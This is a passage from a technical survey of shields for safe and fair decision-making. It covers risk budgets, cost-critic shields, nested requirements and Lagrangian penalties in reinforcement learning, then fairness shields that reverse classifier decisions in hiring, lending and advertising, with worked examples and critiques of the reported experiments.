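When $\beta$ is approximate, the loss in reward approaches zero as the bound improves, provided that some policy has a failure probability strictly below the limit. This condition matters in the courier example when the limit is exactly 0.02, because only the long route meets that limit and any overestimate of its risk leaves no permitted policy.

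### Experiments with the risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall trained neural networks under the shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A network needs a fixed set of outputs, but the corners of the permitted region change with the budget, so the network outputs two actions and the next budgets. If the first action fits the budget, the program takes it. If only the second fits, the program chooses randomly between the two, giving the first the highest probability that the budget allows. In the courier example, the 4/9 lottery results when the first action is the short route and the second is the long one.

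| Task | States | Failure limit | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, small grid | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, large grid | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man | about 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the controller must keep a data buffer from running empty while using fast transmission in at most half of the steps. The grid tasks reward reaching a goal while avoiding bombs or lava, and moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The safety model for Pac-Man leaves out the coins.

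The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. On the bomb and bridge tasks, it reached the highest possible reward of 1 or came close. It learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield, except on the bridge tasks, where it learned much more slowly because an unshielded learner can go straight through the danger.

The other two baselines were constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits each policy update, and PPO-Lagrangian, which penalises violations. Both seemed to learn the constraint, but their rewards were far lower. To check whether the tight limits caused this, the researchers raised the limit to 0.5 and repeated the tests with three runs each. CPO then found the best policy for media streaming and the small bomb grid, though much more slowly than the shielded learner. PPO-Lagrangian didn't converge on either task, and neither baseline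 converged on the harder tasks within a million steps.

The comparison favours the shield because the shield starts with the probabilities that matter for safety, while the baselines have to learn about danger from experience. The comparison shows that this knowledge is very useful when available, but not which method would be best without it.

### Announcing the division before the outcome

The budget shield avoids the conflict between safety and permissiveness that Heck and colleagues found. In their coin-toss example with a limit of 0.5, it makes the controller assign one budget to the north and another to the south before the toss. The two budgets may average at most 0.5, and the bad road needs a budget of 1.

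| Budget in the north | Budget in the south | Bad road in the north | Bad road in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | allowed | blocked |
| 0 | 1 | blocked | allowed |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | allowed with probability 0.5 | allowed with probability 0.5 |

For every safe policy, there is a way to divide the budget so that the shield leaves the policy unchanged. A controller that would take the bad road on both sides can't assign a budget of 1 to both, so it can't break the limit. This doesn't contradict their impossibility theorem, because a harmless controller and a dangerous one must now assign different budgets somewhere, so they no longer give the shield the same information.

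These shields need the controller to supply a budget for every possible next state, but most existing controllers supply only an action. If the operator can inspect the policy, they can compute the right budgets from its Markov chain, but they can also use the chain to check directly whether the policy is safe. If the controller is unknown, the operator has to guess the budgets. Suppose a courier takes the bad road only in the north, which is within the limit, but the operator assigns a budget of 0.5 to each side. The shield then replaces the bad road half the time, even though the policy needed no correction. Budgets therefore suit a controller that learns under the shield better than a finished one, such as the app that picks the courier's route.

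*RECREG* (2026) divides the risk more simply, giving each time step $t$ a risk budget $\varepsilon_t$. A separate safe policy takes over when necessary. If the safe policy meets the overall limit from the start and the step budgets add up to no more than that limit, the combined policy meets it too. The proof adds up the risks of the steps. However, a fixed schedule would give the north and the south the same budget, because the courier reaches them at the same step.

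### Expected cost and a learned estimate

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) applies the idea to limits on expected discounted cost, without requiring a known model. Its motivating example has two actions, no discounting and a cost limit of 0.5. The best policy picks each action half the time, with an expected cost and an expected reward of 0.5. This would happen, for example, if the first action had a cost and a reward of 1 and the second had neither. A classical shield would block the first action. A budget for each run would also block it, because a run with that action costs more than 0.5.

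PROSH replaces the bound $\beta$ with a cost critic, a neural network that learns from observed costs. Its output $Q(s,a)$ estimates the lowest expected discounted cost that is still achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The controller submits a probability $p_a$ and a cost budget $y_a$ for each action. If the current budget is $b$, the shield works as follows:

1. Raise every $y_a$ that is below $Q(s,a)$ to that value.
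2. Compute the average $t = \sum_a p_a y_a$. If $t \leq b$, let the proposal through.
3. Otherwise, mix in the action with the lowest estimate $m$, with probability $w = (t-b)/(t-m)$.

The average budget after step 3 is exactly $b$. In the example, if the controller always proposes the first action, then $t = 1$, $m = 0$ and $b = 0.5$. The shield switches to the second action with probability 0.5, which gives the best policy. If errors in the critic push $b$ below $m$, the shield uses only the action with the lowest estimated cost.

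After action $a$ leads to state $s'$, the new budget is

$$b' = \frac{y_a - Q(s,a)}{\gamma} + \min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The controller keeps any budget beyond the estimated minimum, rescaled for discounting. Without a model, it can't divide this surplus among the next states, so each gets the same amount. This can rule out the best policy. If failure costs 1 in the coin-toss example, both sides get a budget of 0.5. If only the bad road in the north brings a reward, the best safe policy always takes it, but under PROSH the courier can take it only half the time. The paper proves near-optimality only for deterministic environments, where each action has one outcome, and suggests learning how to divide the surplus in other cases.

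The safety guarantee depends on the critic. If no estimate is off by more than $\Delta$ and the starting budget $b_0$ is at least the estimated minimum, then

$$\text{expected discounted cost} \leq b_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

(The paper's main text and appendix scale the starting budget differently. This version follows the proof in the appendix.) The experiments used $\gamma = 0.995$ and cost limits of 5 and 10. With this $\gamma$, an error of 0.01 adds 4 to the bound and an error of 0.1 adds 40. A lower starting budget can compensate for a known error, but $\Delta$ is the largest error over all states and actions, which is very hard to determine for a neural network. $\Delta$ may also be large early in training.

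Exploration loosens the bound further. If the controller follows some other policy with probability $\xi$ at each step, and a step costs at most 1, the extra term is

$$\frac{\xi}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-(1-\xi)\gamma)}.$$

Even one such action in 10,000 steps adds about 3.9. The guarantee is therefore much weaker in practice than the one for the risk budget, and the evidence for PROSH comes mainly from its tests.

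Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on six tasks with four simulated robots, with three runs per task. A step costs 1 if the robot moves too fast or enters a forbidden area. They compared it with five other methods, including CPO, two Lagrangian methods, and PPO-Saute, which gives each run its own budget.

| Task | Cost limit | Cost under PROSH | Reward compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
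| Half Cheetah | 10 | always within the limit | higher than CPO and PPO-Saute |
| Hopper | 10 | always within the limit | lower than PPO-Saute, which was also safe |
| Point Circle | 10 | within the limit after a few steps | higher than PPO-Saute, the only other safe method |
| Car Circle | 10 | within the limit after a few steps | higher than PPO-Saute, slightly lower than CPO |
| Point Goal | 5 | average falls below the limit, with some violations | lower than CPO |
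| Car Goal | 5 | average within the limit, but not its standard deviation | slightly lower than CPO |

PPO-Saute was safe on both Goal tasks but earned almost no reward there. The results suggest that keeping the average within budget reduces performance less than keeping every run within budget, though the stricter method did better on Hopper. Three runs are too few to detect rare violations.

### Budgets for nested requirements

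A risk budget doesn't limit how often the courier ends up on a dangerous road. Suppose that, with probability at least 0.6, the courier must always stay in states from which the parcel arrives with probability at least 0.9. The short road falls below the 0.9 threshold because its delivery probability is 0.8. If the courier takes it with probability $p$, the requirement becomes $0.98(1-p) \geq 0.6$, so $p$ can be at most 0.388. This limit raises the lowest expected cost from 4.22 to 4.45.

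Ohlmann and colleagues showed how to find a policy for such nested requirements by attaching promises to states, but their algorithm doesn't optimise a reward. *SC2*, a 2026 conference paper by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, turns the promises into a shield. The program first computes which combinations of promises a policy can keep from each state. The controller then submits action probabilities and a set of promises for each action and next state. The shield permits the submission if it satisfies the local conditions and every set of promises is among the computed combinations.

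The paper proves that every policy under this shield meets the nested requirement. If the list is complete, the best of these policies is also the best of all policies that meet the requirement. Another theorem covers random mixtures of permitted choices, which matters during training because PPO explores by choosing at random. If the network's output breaks a condition, the program moves the output towards a choice known to be safe until it satisfies every condition.

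Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested SC2 on media streaming, the large bomb grid and two sizes of Pac-Man. From some states, the controller could avoid danger forever with probability at least 0.6, and it had to stay in those states with probability at least 0.5 or 0.9. The researchers interpret the other states as situations where a human might need to take over. The larger Pac-Man model had more than 100,000 states, and the experiments ran on a laptop processor. The paper reports only reward curves, without baselines or measured violation rates. The tests show that learning under the shield is practical on these models, but the evidence for safety comes from the proof.

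### Penalties instead of a shield

Lagrangian methods add a penalty for failure to the cost and adjust it during training. For a failure limit $\lambda$, the learner minimises

$$\text{expected cost} + \eta \times \text{failure probability}$$

and then updates the penalty $\eta$ according to the failure probability $f_k$ of its current policy:

$$\eta_{k+1} = \max(0,\; \eta_k + f_k - \lambda).$$

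The penalty rises while the policy's risk is above the limit and falls while it is below. These methods need no model and work well with large neural networks. But *SC2* points out that their guarantees are asymptotic and so may not hold during training.

Suppose the courier starts with no penalty, has a failure limit of 0.1, and always switches to the best policy for the current penalty. The short route is best until the penalty exceeds 22.2. Each round on the short route raises the penalty by only $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, so the courier breaks the limit for more than 220 rounds. After that, the long route lowers the penalty by 0.08 per round, and the courier soon switches back. In the long run, the courier uses the short route in 4/9 of the rounds. The average failure probability over training approaches 0.1, but each policy has a failure probability of either 0.2 or 0.02. If training stops during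 a short-route round, the final policy is unsafe.

Larger updates shorten the first phase but make the penalty swing more. A learner that changes its policy gradually may stay closer to the 4/9 mixture. In the PROSH tests, both Lagrangian methods exceeded the cost limit on most tasks, although one performed about as well as PROSH on Half Cheetah.

Violations during training matter most when training involves a real robot or real customers. They do no harm in a simulator, where a Lagrangian method may be the easier choice, but the designer still has to check the final policy before using it.

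## Shields that enforce group fairness at the lowest expected cost of intervention

A policy can satisfy demographic parity in expectation and still treat two groups very differently in a particular run. Suppose a lender's classifier accepts every applicant with probability 1/2. If each of two groups has 50 applicants, their acceptance rates will differ by more than 0.1 in about 27 per cent of runs. A regulator who checks last quarter's decisions sees only one run. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits the bias measured at the end of every run. Its shield reverses some of the classifier's decisions to stay within that limit, at the lowest expected intervention cost.

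### Applicants, recommendations and measured bias

Applicants arrive one at a time. For each applicant, the shield receives the group $g$, the classifier's recommendation $r$ (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and the cost $c$ of reversing it. The shield then makes the final decision and incurs the cost $c$ if the decision differs from $r$. The cost can be the same for everyone, or it can depend on the classifier's confidence, so that borderline recommendations have a lower cost of reversal.

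The shield also takes as input the horizon $T$, which is the total number of applicants, and the probability $\theta(g,r,c)$ of each kind of applicant. In the model, applicants arrive independently and earlier decisions don't affect who applies later.

Cano and colleagues calculate bias from the decisions actually made:

| Measure | Rate for each group | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | share of applicants accepted | difference between the two rates |
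| Equal opportunity | share of qualified applicants accepted | difference between the two rates |
| Disparate impact | share of applicants accepted | ratio of the two rates |

If a rate is undefined because a group has no applicants to count, the bias is 0. For equal opportunity, the shield observes only after its decision whether the applicant was qualified.

The bias must be at most $\kappa$ after $T$ applicants on every possible run, though it may be higher before then. If a run that ends with too much bias counts as a failure, this requirement is a failure limit of zero, so a classical shield could enforce it. But a classical shield allows any recommendation that still leaves some way to finish within the threshold, which may postpone the intervention until its cost is high. The optimal shields in Tempest take intervention costs into account but don't guarantee a limit. The fairness shield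 takes these costs into account and also guarantees that the bias ends within the threshold.

### The dynamic program

Let $v(\tau)$ be the lowest expected cost of all future interventions after history $\tau$. Once all $T$ applicants have received a decision, nothing can change, so

$$v(\tau) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the bias is at most } \kappa, \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For shorter histories, the calculation works backwards:

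$$v(\tau) = \sum_{(g,r,c)} \theta(g,r,c)\, \min\big\{\, v(\tau,g,r),\;\; c + v(\tau,g,1-r) \,\big\}.$$

Here $v(\tau,g,y)$ is the value after an applicant from group $g$ receives decision $y$. For each kind of applicant, the formula compares following the recommendation with reversing it, and the shield takes the cheaper option. (The paper's one-line statement of this rule leaves out the immediate cost $c$, but its proof includes it.)

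The infinite value makes the fairness limit part of the cost. If some possible next applicant leaves only options of infinite value, the sum is infinite, however unlikely that applicant is. A history therefore has infinite value exactly when some sequence of future applicants would make the bias too high whatever the shield did. If the shield starts from a history with finite value, it never enters one with infinite value.

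In one example, two applicants are each equally likely to come from group a or group b. The classifier recommends every applicant from a and none from b. Reversing a decision costs 1, and the shield must end with no bias.

Suppose the first applicant comes from a and the shield accepts them. If the second also comes from a, no intervention is necessary. If the second comes from b, following the recommendation would give acceptance rates of 1 and 0, so the shield has to accept that applicant at a cost of 1. Accepting the first applicant therefore has an expected future cost of 0.5. Rejecting them would avoid any later intervention but costs 1 immediately. The same reasoning applies if the first applicant comes from b, so

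$$v(\text{start}) = \tfrac12 \min\{0.5,\; 1+0\} + \tfrac12 \min\{0.5,\; 1+0\} = 0.5.$$

The shield always follows the first recommendation. It reverses the second if the applicants come from different groups, which happens half the time.

Now suppose the first applicant is a borderline case from group a, with a reversal cost of only 0.3. This is less than the expected cost of 0.5 from waiting, so the shield rejects them immediately, before it has to intervene. If the second applicant also comes from group a, the reversal was unnecessary.

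*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives a larger example, in which a company hires from two language groups, A and B. It considers 50 candidates, and the bias threshold is 0.2. After 48 candidates, 24 from each group, the company has accepted 12 from A and 17 from B. The gap in acceptance rates is $5/24 \approx 0.208$, slightly above the threshold. The next candidate comes from B, and the classifier recommends accepting them.

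| Decision now | Rate in A | Rate in B | Decision required for the last candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 12/24 | 18/25 | accept if from A, reject if from B |
| reject | 12/24 | 17/25 | none |

Suppose that the four combinations of group and recommendation are equally likely for the last candidate, and that a later reversal costs 1. Accepting the current candidate then leads to a reversal half the time, for an expected cost of 0.5. The shield should therefore accept the candidate unless rejecting them costs less than 0.5.

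### From histories to counters

Calculating $v$ separately for every history quickly becomes impossible as the number of applicants grows. With two groups, two recommendations, two decisions and a constant cost, each applicant adds one of eight possible entries to the history. For 100 applicants, there are $8^{100}$ possible histories, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

For demographic parity, the final bias depends only on how many people from each group applied and how many of them were accepted. Future applicants don't depend on the past, so two histories with the same four counts have the same value. For up to 100 applicants, there are only about 4.6 million combinations of these counts, and the shield needs one value for each.

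For a measure with $p$ counters and a horizon of $T$, time and memory grow at most in proportion to $T^p$ times the number of kinds of applicants. This bound is polynomial in the horizon, but it grows quickly when a measure needs many counters. Equal opportunity takes six in the paper's implementation. Four count the qualified applicants and acceptances in each group, one counts the unqualified applicants, and one stores the latest decision until the shield observes whether that applicant was qualified.

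### When the threshold is feasible

A shield that starts from an empty record can always meet the threshold for demographic parity and equal opportunity. Accepting everyone gives each group a rate of 1, so the bias is 0, and rejecting everyone also gives a bias of 0. The value at the start is therefore finite for every horizon and threshold.

The shield sometimes has to come close to one of these extreme policies. Suppose the first 99 of 100 applicants come from the same group and the threshold is 0.1. The last applicant may come from the other group, whose acceptance rate would then be 0 or 1, so the shield must keep the first group's rate either at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

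Such uneven arrivals, which Cano and colleagues consider rare in most applications, are more common when one group is small. In one of their datasets, the smaller group makes up 2.59 per cent of the people, so in about 7 per cent of runs the first 99 people would all come from the larger group.

Past decisions can make the threshold impossible to meet even if they are unbiased overall. Suppose each group has had two applicants and one acceptance, so both acceptance rates are 1/2. If one more applicant arrives, the rate in their group becomes either 1/3 or 2/3. Either way, the two groups' rates differ by 1/6, which exceeds a threshold of 0.1.

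The number of remaining applicants also matters. If two more are due, the shield can reject the next one and still bring the bias to 0 with its decision on the last. If the last applicant comes from the same group as the rejected one, the shield accepts them and that group's rate returns to 2/4. If they come from the other group, the shield rejects them and both rates become 1/3.

Cano and colleagues also describe a record with two applicants from one group and 98 from the other, with half of each group accepted. They argue that the next 100 applicants could make it impossible to keep the gap between the groups' acceptance rates within 0.1, if the first 99 come from the larger group and the last from the smaller one. Their argument requires the gap to be within 0.1 whether the shield accepts or rejects the last applicant. But the shield makes that decision, so one acceptable option is enough.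 It could bring the larger group's acceptance rate to about 0.42 and then reject the last applicant, which leaves a gap of about 0.09.

### Why a wrong estimate harms cost but not fairness

The probabilities $\theta$ usually come from data and may be wrong. As with a classical shield, such errors don't affect the guarantee at the end of a finite horizon, because whether a value is infinite depends only on which applicants are possible.

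A wrong probability estimate can raise the shield's expected cost. In the two-applicant example with the borderline case, suppose the shield uses a probability of 0.5 that the second applicant comes from b, when the true probability is 0.1. It then rejects the first applicant immediately at a cost of 0.3, although waiting would cost only 0.1 on average. Both choices lead to a fair result.

Cano Córdoba states the guarantee for estimates that give positive probability to the same kinds of applicant as the true distribution. The guarantee can fail if the estimate leaves out a kind that does occur. Suppose a shield for three applicants assumes that everyone comes from group a. It may accept one of the first two and reject the other. If the third comes from group b, the gap will be 1/2 whatever the shield does. If the estimate had given group b even a tiny probability, the shield would have treated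 the first two alike.

When decisions change people's later prospects, as in the loan simulation by Wen and colleagues, the shield needs a different model. Cano and colleagues suggest replacing $\theta$ in the recursion with probabilities that depend on the history, but leave the details to future work. The table might then have to store more than the fairness counters, since two records with the same counts could give different probabilities.

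### Three shields for repeated checks

A company may have to show every quarter, rather than once, that its decisions are fair. Periodic fairness requires the bias since the start to be at most $\kappa$ after $T, 2T, 3T, \dots$ applicants. The bias can exceed $\kappa$ between these moments, which Cano Córdoba compares to examination dates. The bias calculated only from the applicants in a later period can also exceed $\kappa$.

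Ideally, the shield would minimise the highest expected cost of any period, but it is unknown whether a shield that achieves this minimum always exists. Cano and colleagues instead propose three methods that guarantee periodic fairness under additional conditions. The methods apply to biases measured as the difference between two rates, such as demographic parity and equal opportunity, but not to disparate impact.

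**Static-Fair** computes one finite-horizon shield and restarts it with an empty record at the start of each period. Each period is then fair, but the periods combined may not be. The following example uses a construction from the paper, with a threshold of 0.1 and 100 applicants per period.

| Period | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 89 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 0.089 |
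| both | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.8 |

Most applicants from A arrived in the period when the company accepted nearly everyone, and most from B in the period when it accepted hardly anyone. This can't happen if each group's size stays the same from period to period, because the total gap is then the average of the signed gaps for each period. Cano and colleagues proved the guarantee for two groups of equal size, and Cano Córdoba extended it to groups of different but constant sizes.

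Even small changes in group size can break the guarantee. Suppose the shield accepts 3 of 5 applicants from A and 2 of 4 from B in one period, and 2 of 4 from A and 2 of 5 from B in the next. The acceptance rates differ by 0.1 in each period but by $5/9 - 4/9 \approx 0.11$ overall.

**Static-BW**, where BW stands for "bounded welfare", keeps each group's acceptance rate between fixed bounds $l$ and $u$ in every period, with $u - l \leq \kappa$. A group's overall rate lies between its lowest and highest per-period rates, so it stays within the same bounds. The two groups' overall rates therefore differ by at most $\kappa$, even if the group sizes change.

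Very small groups may have no possible rate between the bounds. With two applicants, for example, the only possible rates are 0, 1/2 and 1, none of which lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The method needs at least $\lceil 1/(u-l) \rceil$ people from each group in every period, or 10 if the bounds are 0.1 apart. If either group has fewer than that in a period, the shield drops the fairness requirement for that period.

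In a period of 50 applicants, groups of equal expected size almost always include at least 10 people each. A group with a share of 2.59 per cent reaches 10 less than once in a million periods. The fixed bounds can also make the shield intervene often even when the classifier is already fair. If a classifier accepts 70 per cent of both groups and the upper bound is 0.5, the shield has to reverse about a fifth of all decisions.

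**Dynamic** computes a new finite-horizon shield at the start of each period, using the record so far. It can therefore compensate for earlier bias, and it doesn't have to keep the acceptance rates within fixed bounds. The guarantee requires

$$\frac{1}{n_a} + \frac{1}{n_b} \leq \kappa + \varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the bias at the start of the period, and $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the total group sizes at its end. This must hold for every possible set of arrivals in the period.

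To see why this condition is enough, suppose A has the higher acceptance rate at the start. The shield can keep accepting people at each group's old rate, rounding the number of new acceptances down for A and up for B. Rounding lowers A's rate by at most $1/n_a$ and raises B's by at most $1/n_b$, so the final difference in rates is between $\varphi - (1/n_a + 1/n_b)$ and $\varphi$. The lower bound is at least $-\kappa$ by the condition, and the upper bound is at most $\kappa$ because the record was fair at the start.

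With a threshold of 0.1 and no bias so far, 20 past applicants from each group are enough to meet the condition, and it becomes easier to meet as the record grows. When the condition fails, the method places no fairness requirement on the next period, so the shield with the lowest expected cost never intervenes. An operator should therefore check the condition at the start of each period.

### Tests over a single horizon

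Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard datasets with seven choices of protected attribute.

| Dataset | Prediction | People | Attribute | Share of smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income | 43,131 | race | 9.8% |
| Adult | income | 45,222 | gender | 32.5% |
| Bank Marketing | credit | 41,188 | age | 2.6% |
| COMPAS | reoffending | 6,172 | gender | 19.0% |
| COMPAS | reoffending | 6,172 | race | 34.1% |
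| German Credit | credit | 1,000 | gender | 31.0% |
| German Credit | credit | 1,000 | age | 19.0% |

The experiments used neural networks trained in five ways. The baseline, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), optimises only for predictive accuracy. The other four, DiffDP, HSIC, LAFTR and Prejudice Remover, also penalise dependence on the protected attribute during training. The bias thresholds were 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. Each setting had 30 simulated runs, with 100 applicants for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity.

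Every reversal cost 1. To compute the shields, the researchers estimated only the size of each group and assumed that the classifier recommended half of its members. This assumption is far from accurate for Bank Marketing, where only 11 per cent of people have a positive label, so the experiment is a useful test of the claim about wrong estimates.

Without a shield, 44 per cent of runs exceeded the bias threshold for demographic parity (the main text's figure; an appendix gives 42.5 per cent), and 65 per cent exceeded the threshold for equal opportunity. No shielded run exceeded either threshold, and the median bias in shielded runs was 42 per cent of the threshold for demographic parity and 21 per cent for equal opportunity. Bias often ends well below the threshold because the shield must also allow for arrivals that don't happen.

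The researchers measured the loss of utility as the difference in accuracy between unshielded and shielded decisions. The table shows this loss, in per cent, for the ERM classifier.

| Dataset | Demographic parity, threshold 0.1 | Demographic parity, threshold 0.2 | Equal opportunity, threshold 0.1 | Equal opportunity, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 1.9 | 0.6 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
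| Bank Marketing, age | 8.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| COMPAS, race | 1.0 | 0.3 | 18.9 | 11.1 |
| German Credit, gender | 0.5 | 0.2 | 54.4 | 24.6 |

For demographic parity, the loss of accuracy is small except on Bank Marketing. The smaller group there is only 2.6 per cent of the people, so most of the lost accuracy must come from decisions about the larger group. This is probably because a group of two or three people can have only a few different acceptance rates, and the shield has to adjust the larger group's rate to match one of them.

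Training for fairness usually reduces the number of interventions needed for demographic parity. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, training with DiffDP lowered the loss at a threshold of 0.1 from 1.9 to 0.4 per cent. The dataset made more difference than the training method.

The losses for equal opportunity are much harder to justify. The ERM classifier is right for about 75 per cent of people in German Credit, so a loss of 54 per cent means the shielded decisions were wrong more often than right. Rejecting everyone would also satisfy equal opportunity, but it would lower accuracy from 91 to 89 per cent on Bank Marketing, from 85 to 75 on Adult, from 65 to 54 on COMPAS and from 76 to 30 on German Credit. The reported losses follow a similar pattern, which suggests that the shield often rejected nearly everyone. A better estimate of the recommendations, or costs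 that reflect the classifier's confidence, might reduce the loss, but the experiments didn't test either.

On a workstation with 32 GB of memory, computing a shield took about one second and 30 MB for demographic parity, and 1.5 seconds and 1.3 GB for equal opportunity. A longer horizon would be much more demanding for equal opportunity because it requires additional counters.

### Tests over repeated periods

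The experiments on periodic shields used the ERM classifier and simulated ten periods of 50 applicants, with 20 runs per setting. The table gives the share of runs in which the condition for the guarantee held and the share that stayed fair.

| Shield | Demographic parity: condition held | Demographic parity: fair | Equal opportunity: condition held | Equal opportunity: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
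| Static-Fair | 0% | 95.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Static-BW | 43.8% | 83.1% | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 49.8% | 100% |

Static-Fair worked well in practice even though its condition never held, which suggests that the extreme examples above are uncommon in random arrivals. Static-BW's guarantee allows group sizes to change, but in these tests it often dropped its requirement because it had too few people from one group. This happened most often for equal opportunity, where only qualified applicants count.

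The 100 per cent figure for the Dynamic shield's condition is puzzling. In Bank Marketing, an average of only 1.3 of the first 50 applicants belong to the smaller group. Even at the highest threshold of 0.2, the condition requires at least three, because the next period may bring no more applicants from that group. Most runs on this dataset should therefore fail the condition after the first period. The researchers may have used a less strict check, such as whether a feasible shield existed for the actual record.

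Accuracy losses at a threshold of 0.1, again in per cent, show how much the shields differ for demographic parity:

| Dataset | Static-Fair | Static-BW | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 3.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 6.9 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| COMPAS, race | 2.0 | 8.4 | 0.5 |
| German Credit, gender | 3.7 | 9.6 | 0.8 |

The Dynamic shield loses the least accuracy because each decision affects the bias less as the record grows. Its losses shrink in later periods, while the static shields start again each period. For equal opportunity, Static-BW loses less accuracy than Static-Fair on several datasets, but mainly because it is often inactive.

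The static shields need no further computation once the system is running, so Cano and colleagues recommend them for fast decisions such as online advertising. Dynamic shields suit decisions such as bank loans, where a pause of about a second between periods does no harm.

A later paper, *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026), also found that the Dynamic shield intervenes less but leaves more bias. It compared both methods with a shield that intervenes at random, using the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS datasets and a demographic parity threshold of 0.15. The results below were measured after 500 applicants and averaged over 18 combinations of dataset, attribute and classifier.

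| Shield | Interventions | Final bias |
|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | 23.5 | 0.036 |
| Dynamic | 5.9 | 0.072 |

The Dynamic shield minimises the cost of keeping the bias within the threshold, and its objective does not reward reducing the bias further. For example, with the ERM classifier on the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, it finished with a bias of 0.13. An operator who wants the bias to approach zero over time has to specify that as a separate requirement.

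## Shields that intervene at random to keep decisions fair

Deterministic fairness shields limit bias at fixed dates but have no separate target for the long run. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano and colleagues set one target for every moment after a starting period and a second, usually narrower, target for the limit. An energy shield reverses decisions at random, and does so more often the further the record has moved from a chosen value.

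### Running and limit targets

Their main example is a platform that shows each visitor an advert from company A or company B. The companies bid the same amount, so each should get about half of the adverts. Let an acceptance be a decision to show A's advert, and suppose that the platform's algorithm accepts with probability $p$ each time, independently of the past. If $z_i$ is 1 when the final decision is an acceptance and 0 otherwise, the running average after $t$ decisions is

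$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i.$$

Running fairness requires $\mu_t$ to stay within a running target, such as $[0.4, 0.6]$, at every moment after a burn-in of $\tau$ decisions. Limit fairness requires $\mu_t$ to converge to a value in a limit target, such as $[0.49, 0.51]$, which lies inside the running target.

The burn-in is necessary because the average of a few decisions can take only a few values. After four decisions, the average can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so no shield could keep it between 0.6 and 0.7. The length of the burn-in is also a policy choice, because neither target limits unfairness until the burn-in ends.

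The decisions and the reversals are both random, so the designer accepts a small probability $\delta$ that the average leaves the running target at some point. Limit fairness can hold with probability 1, but there is no fixed time after which the average is certain to stay within the limit target.

### The fixed point

The energy function $\zeta$ gives the probability of reversing a decision for each value of the average $\mu$. It must be smooth, zero and flat at a pivot $k$, positive at 0 and 1, and never decreasing as the average moves away from $k$. When the average is above the pivot, the shield reverses each acceptance with probability $\zeta(\mu)$ and lets every rejection through. Otherwise, it reverses each rejection with the same probability and lets every acceptance through.

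Above the pivot, a final acceptance therefore requires an original acceptance that the shield doesn't reverse. Below it, a reversed rejection also counts. The probability that the next final decision is an acceptance is

$$f(\mu) = \begin{cases} p + (1-p)\,\zeta(\mu) & \text{if } \mu \leq k, \\ p\,(1-\zeta(\mu)) & \text{if } \mu > k. \end{cases}$$

Decision $t+1$ changes the average by $(f(\mu_t) - \mu_t)/(t+1)$ in expectation. The average tends to rise when $f(\mu) > \mu$ and fall when $f(\mu) < \mu$, so it settles at a fixed point $\mu^*$ with $f(\mu^*) = \mu^*$. Since $f$ never increases with $\mu$, there is exactly one such point, and it lies between $p$ and $k$.

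Suppose $p = 0.7$, the desired average is 0.5, and the designer chooses $\zeta(\mu) = 3(\mu - 0.5)^2$. Writing $x = \mu^* - 0.5$ gives

$$0.7\,(1 - 3x^2) = 0.5 + x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2.1x^2 + x - 0.2 = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x \approx 0.152.$$

The average settles near 0.652, where the shield reverses about 7 per cent of acceptances. It can't settle at 0.5 because the shield never intervenes there, so the algorithm's own acceptance rate of 0.7 would raise the average again.

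A steeper function reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With $\zeta(\mu) = 1 - e^{-128(\mu-0.5)^2}$, the average settles near 0.544, still outside $[0.49, 0.51]$. To settle at $\mu^*$, the function needs the value

$$\zeta(\mu^*) = 1 - \frac{\mu^*}{p} \quad \text{for } \mu^* \leq p, \qquad \zeta(\mu^*) = 1 - \frac{1-\mu^*}{1-p} \quad \text{for } \mu^* > p.$$

For $p = 0.7$ and $\mu^* = 0.5$ this is 2/7, so the pivot must be below 0.5. One function that works is $1 - e^{-33.6(\mu-0.4)^2}$. Hitting a narrow target also requires a good estimate of $p$. If the true rate were 0.8, the same shield would settle near 0.515 and miss the limit target.

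Placing the pivot beyond the limit target isn't enough by itself to meet that target. Cano and colleagues simulated two shields with $p = 0.65$, a pivot of 0.4 and a limit target of exactly 0.5. The fixed-point equation gives about 0.588 for one and 0.453 for the other, so both settle inside the running target of $[0.4, 0.6]$ but neither meets the limit target.

### Convergence and the long-run intervention rate

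If $p$ stays constant and $\zeta$ has the properties above, the average converges to $\mu^*$ with probability 1. The proof relies on the step sizes $1/t$. Their sum is infinite, so the average can reach $\mu^*$ from any distance, and the sum of their squares is finite, so the effect of random noise vanishes over time. The squared error shrinks faster than $1/t^\lambda$ for every $\lambda$ below 1.

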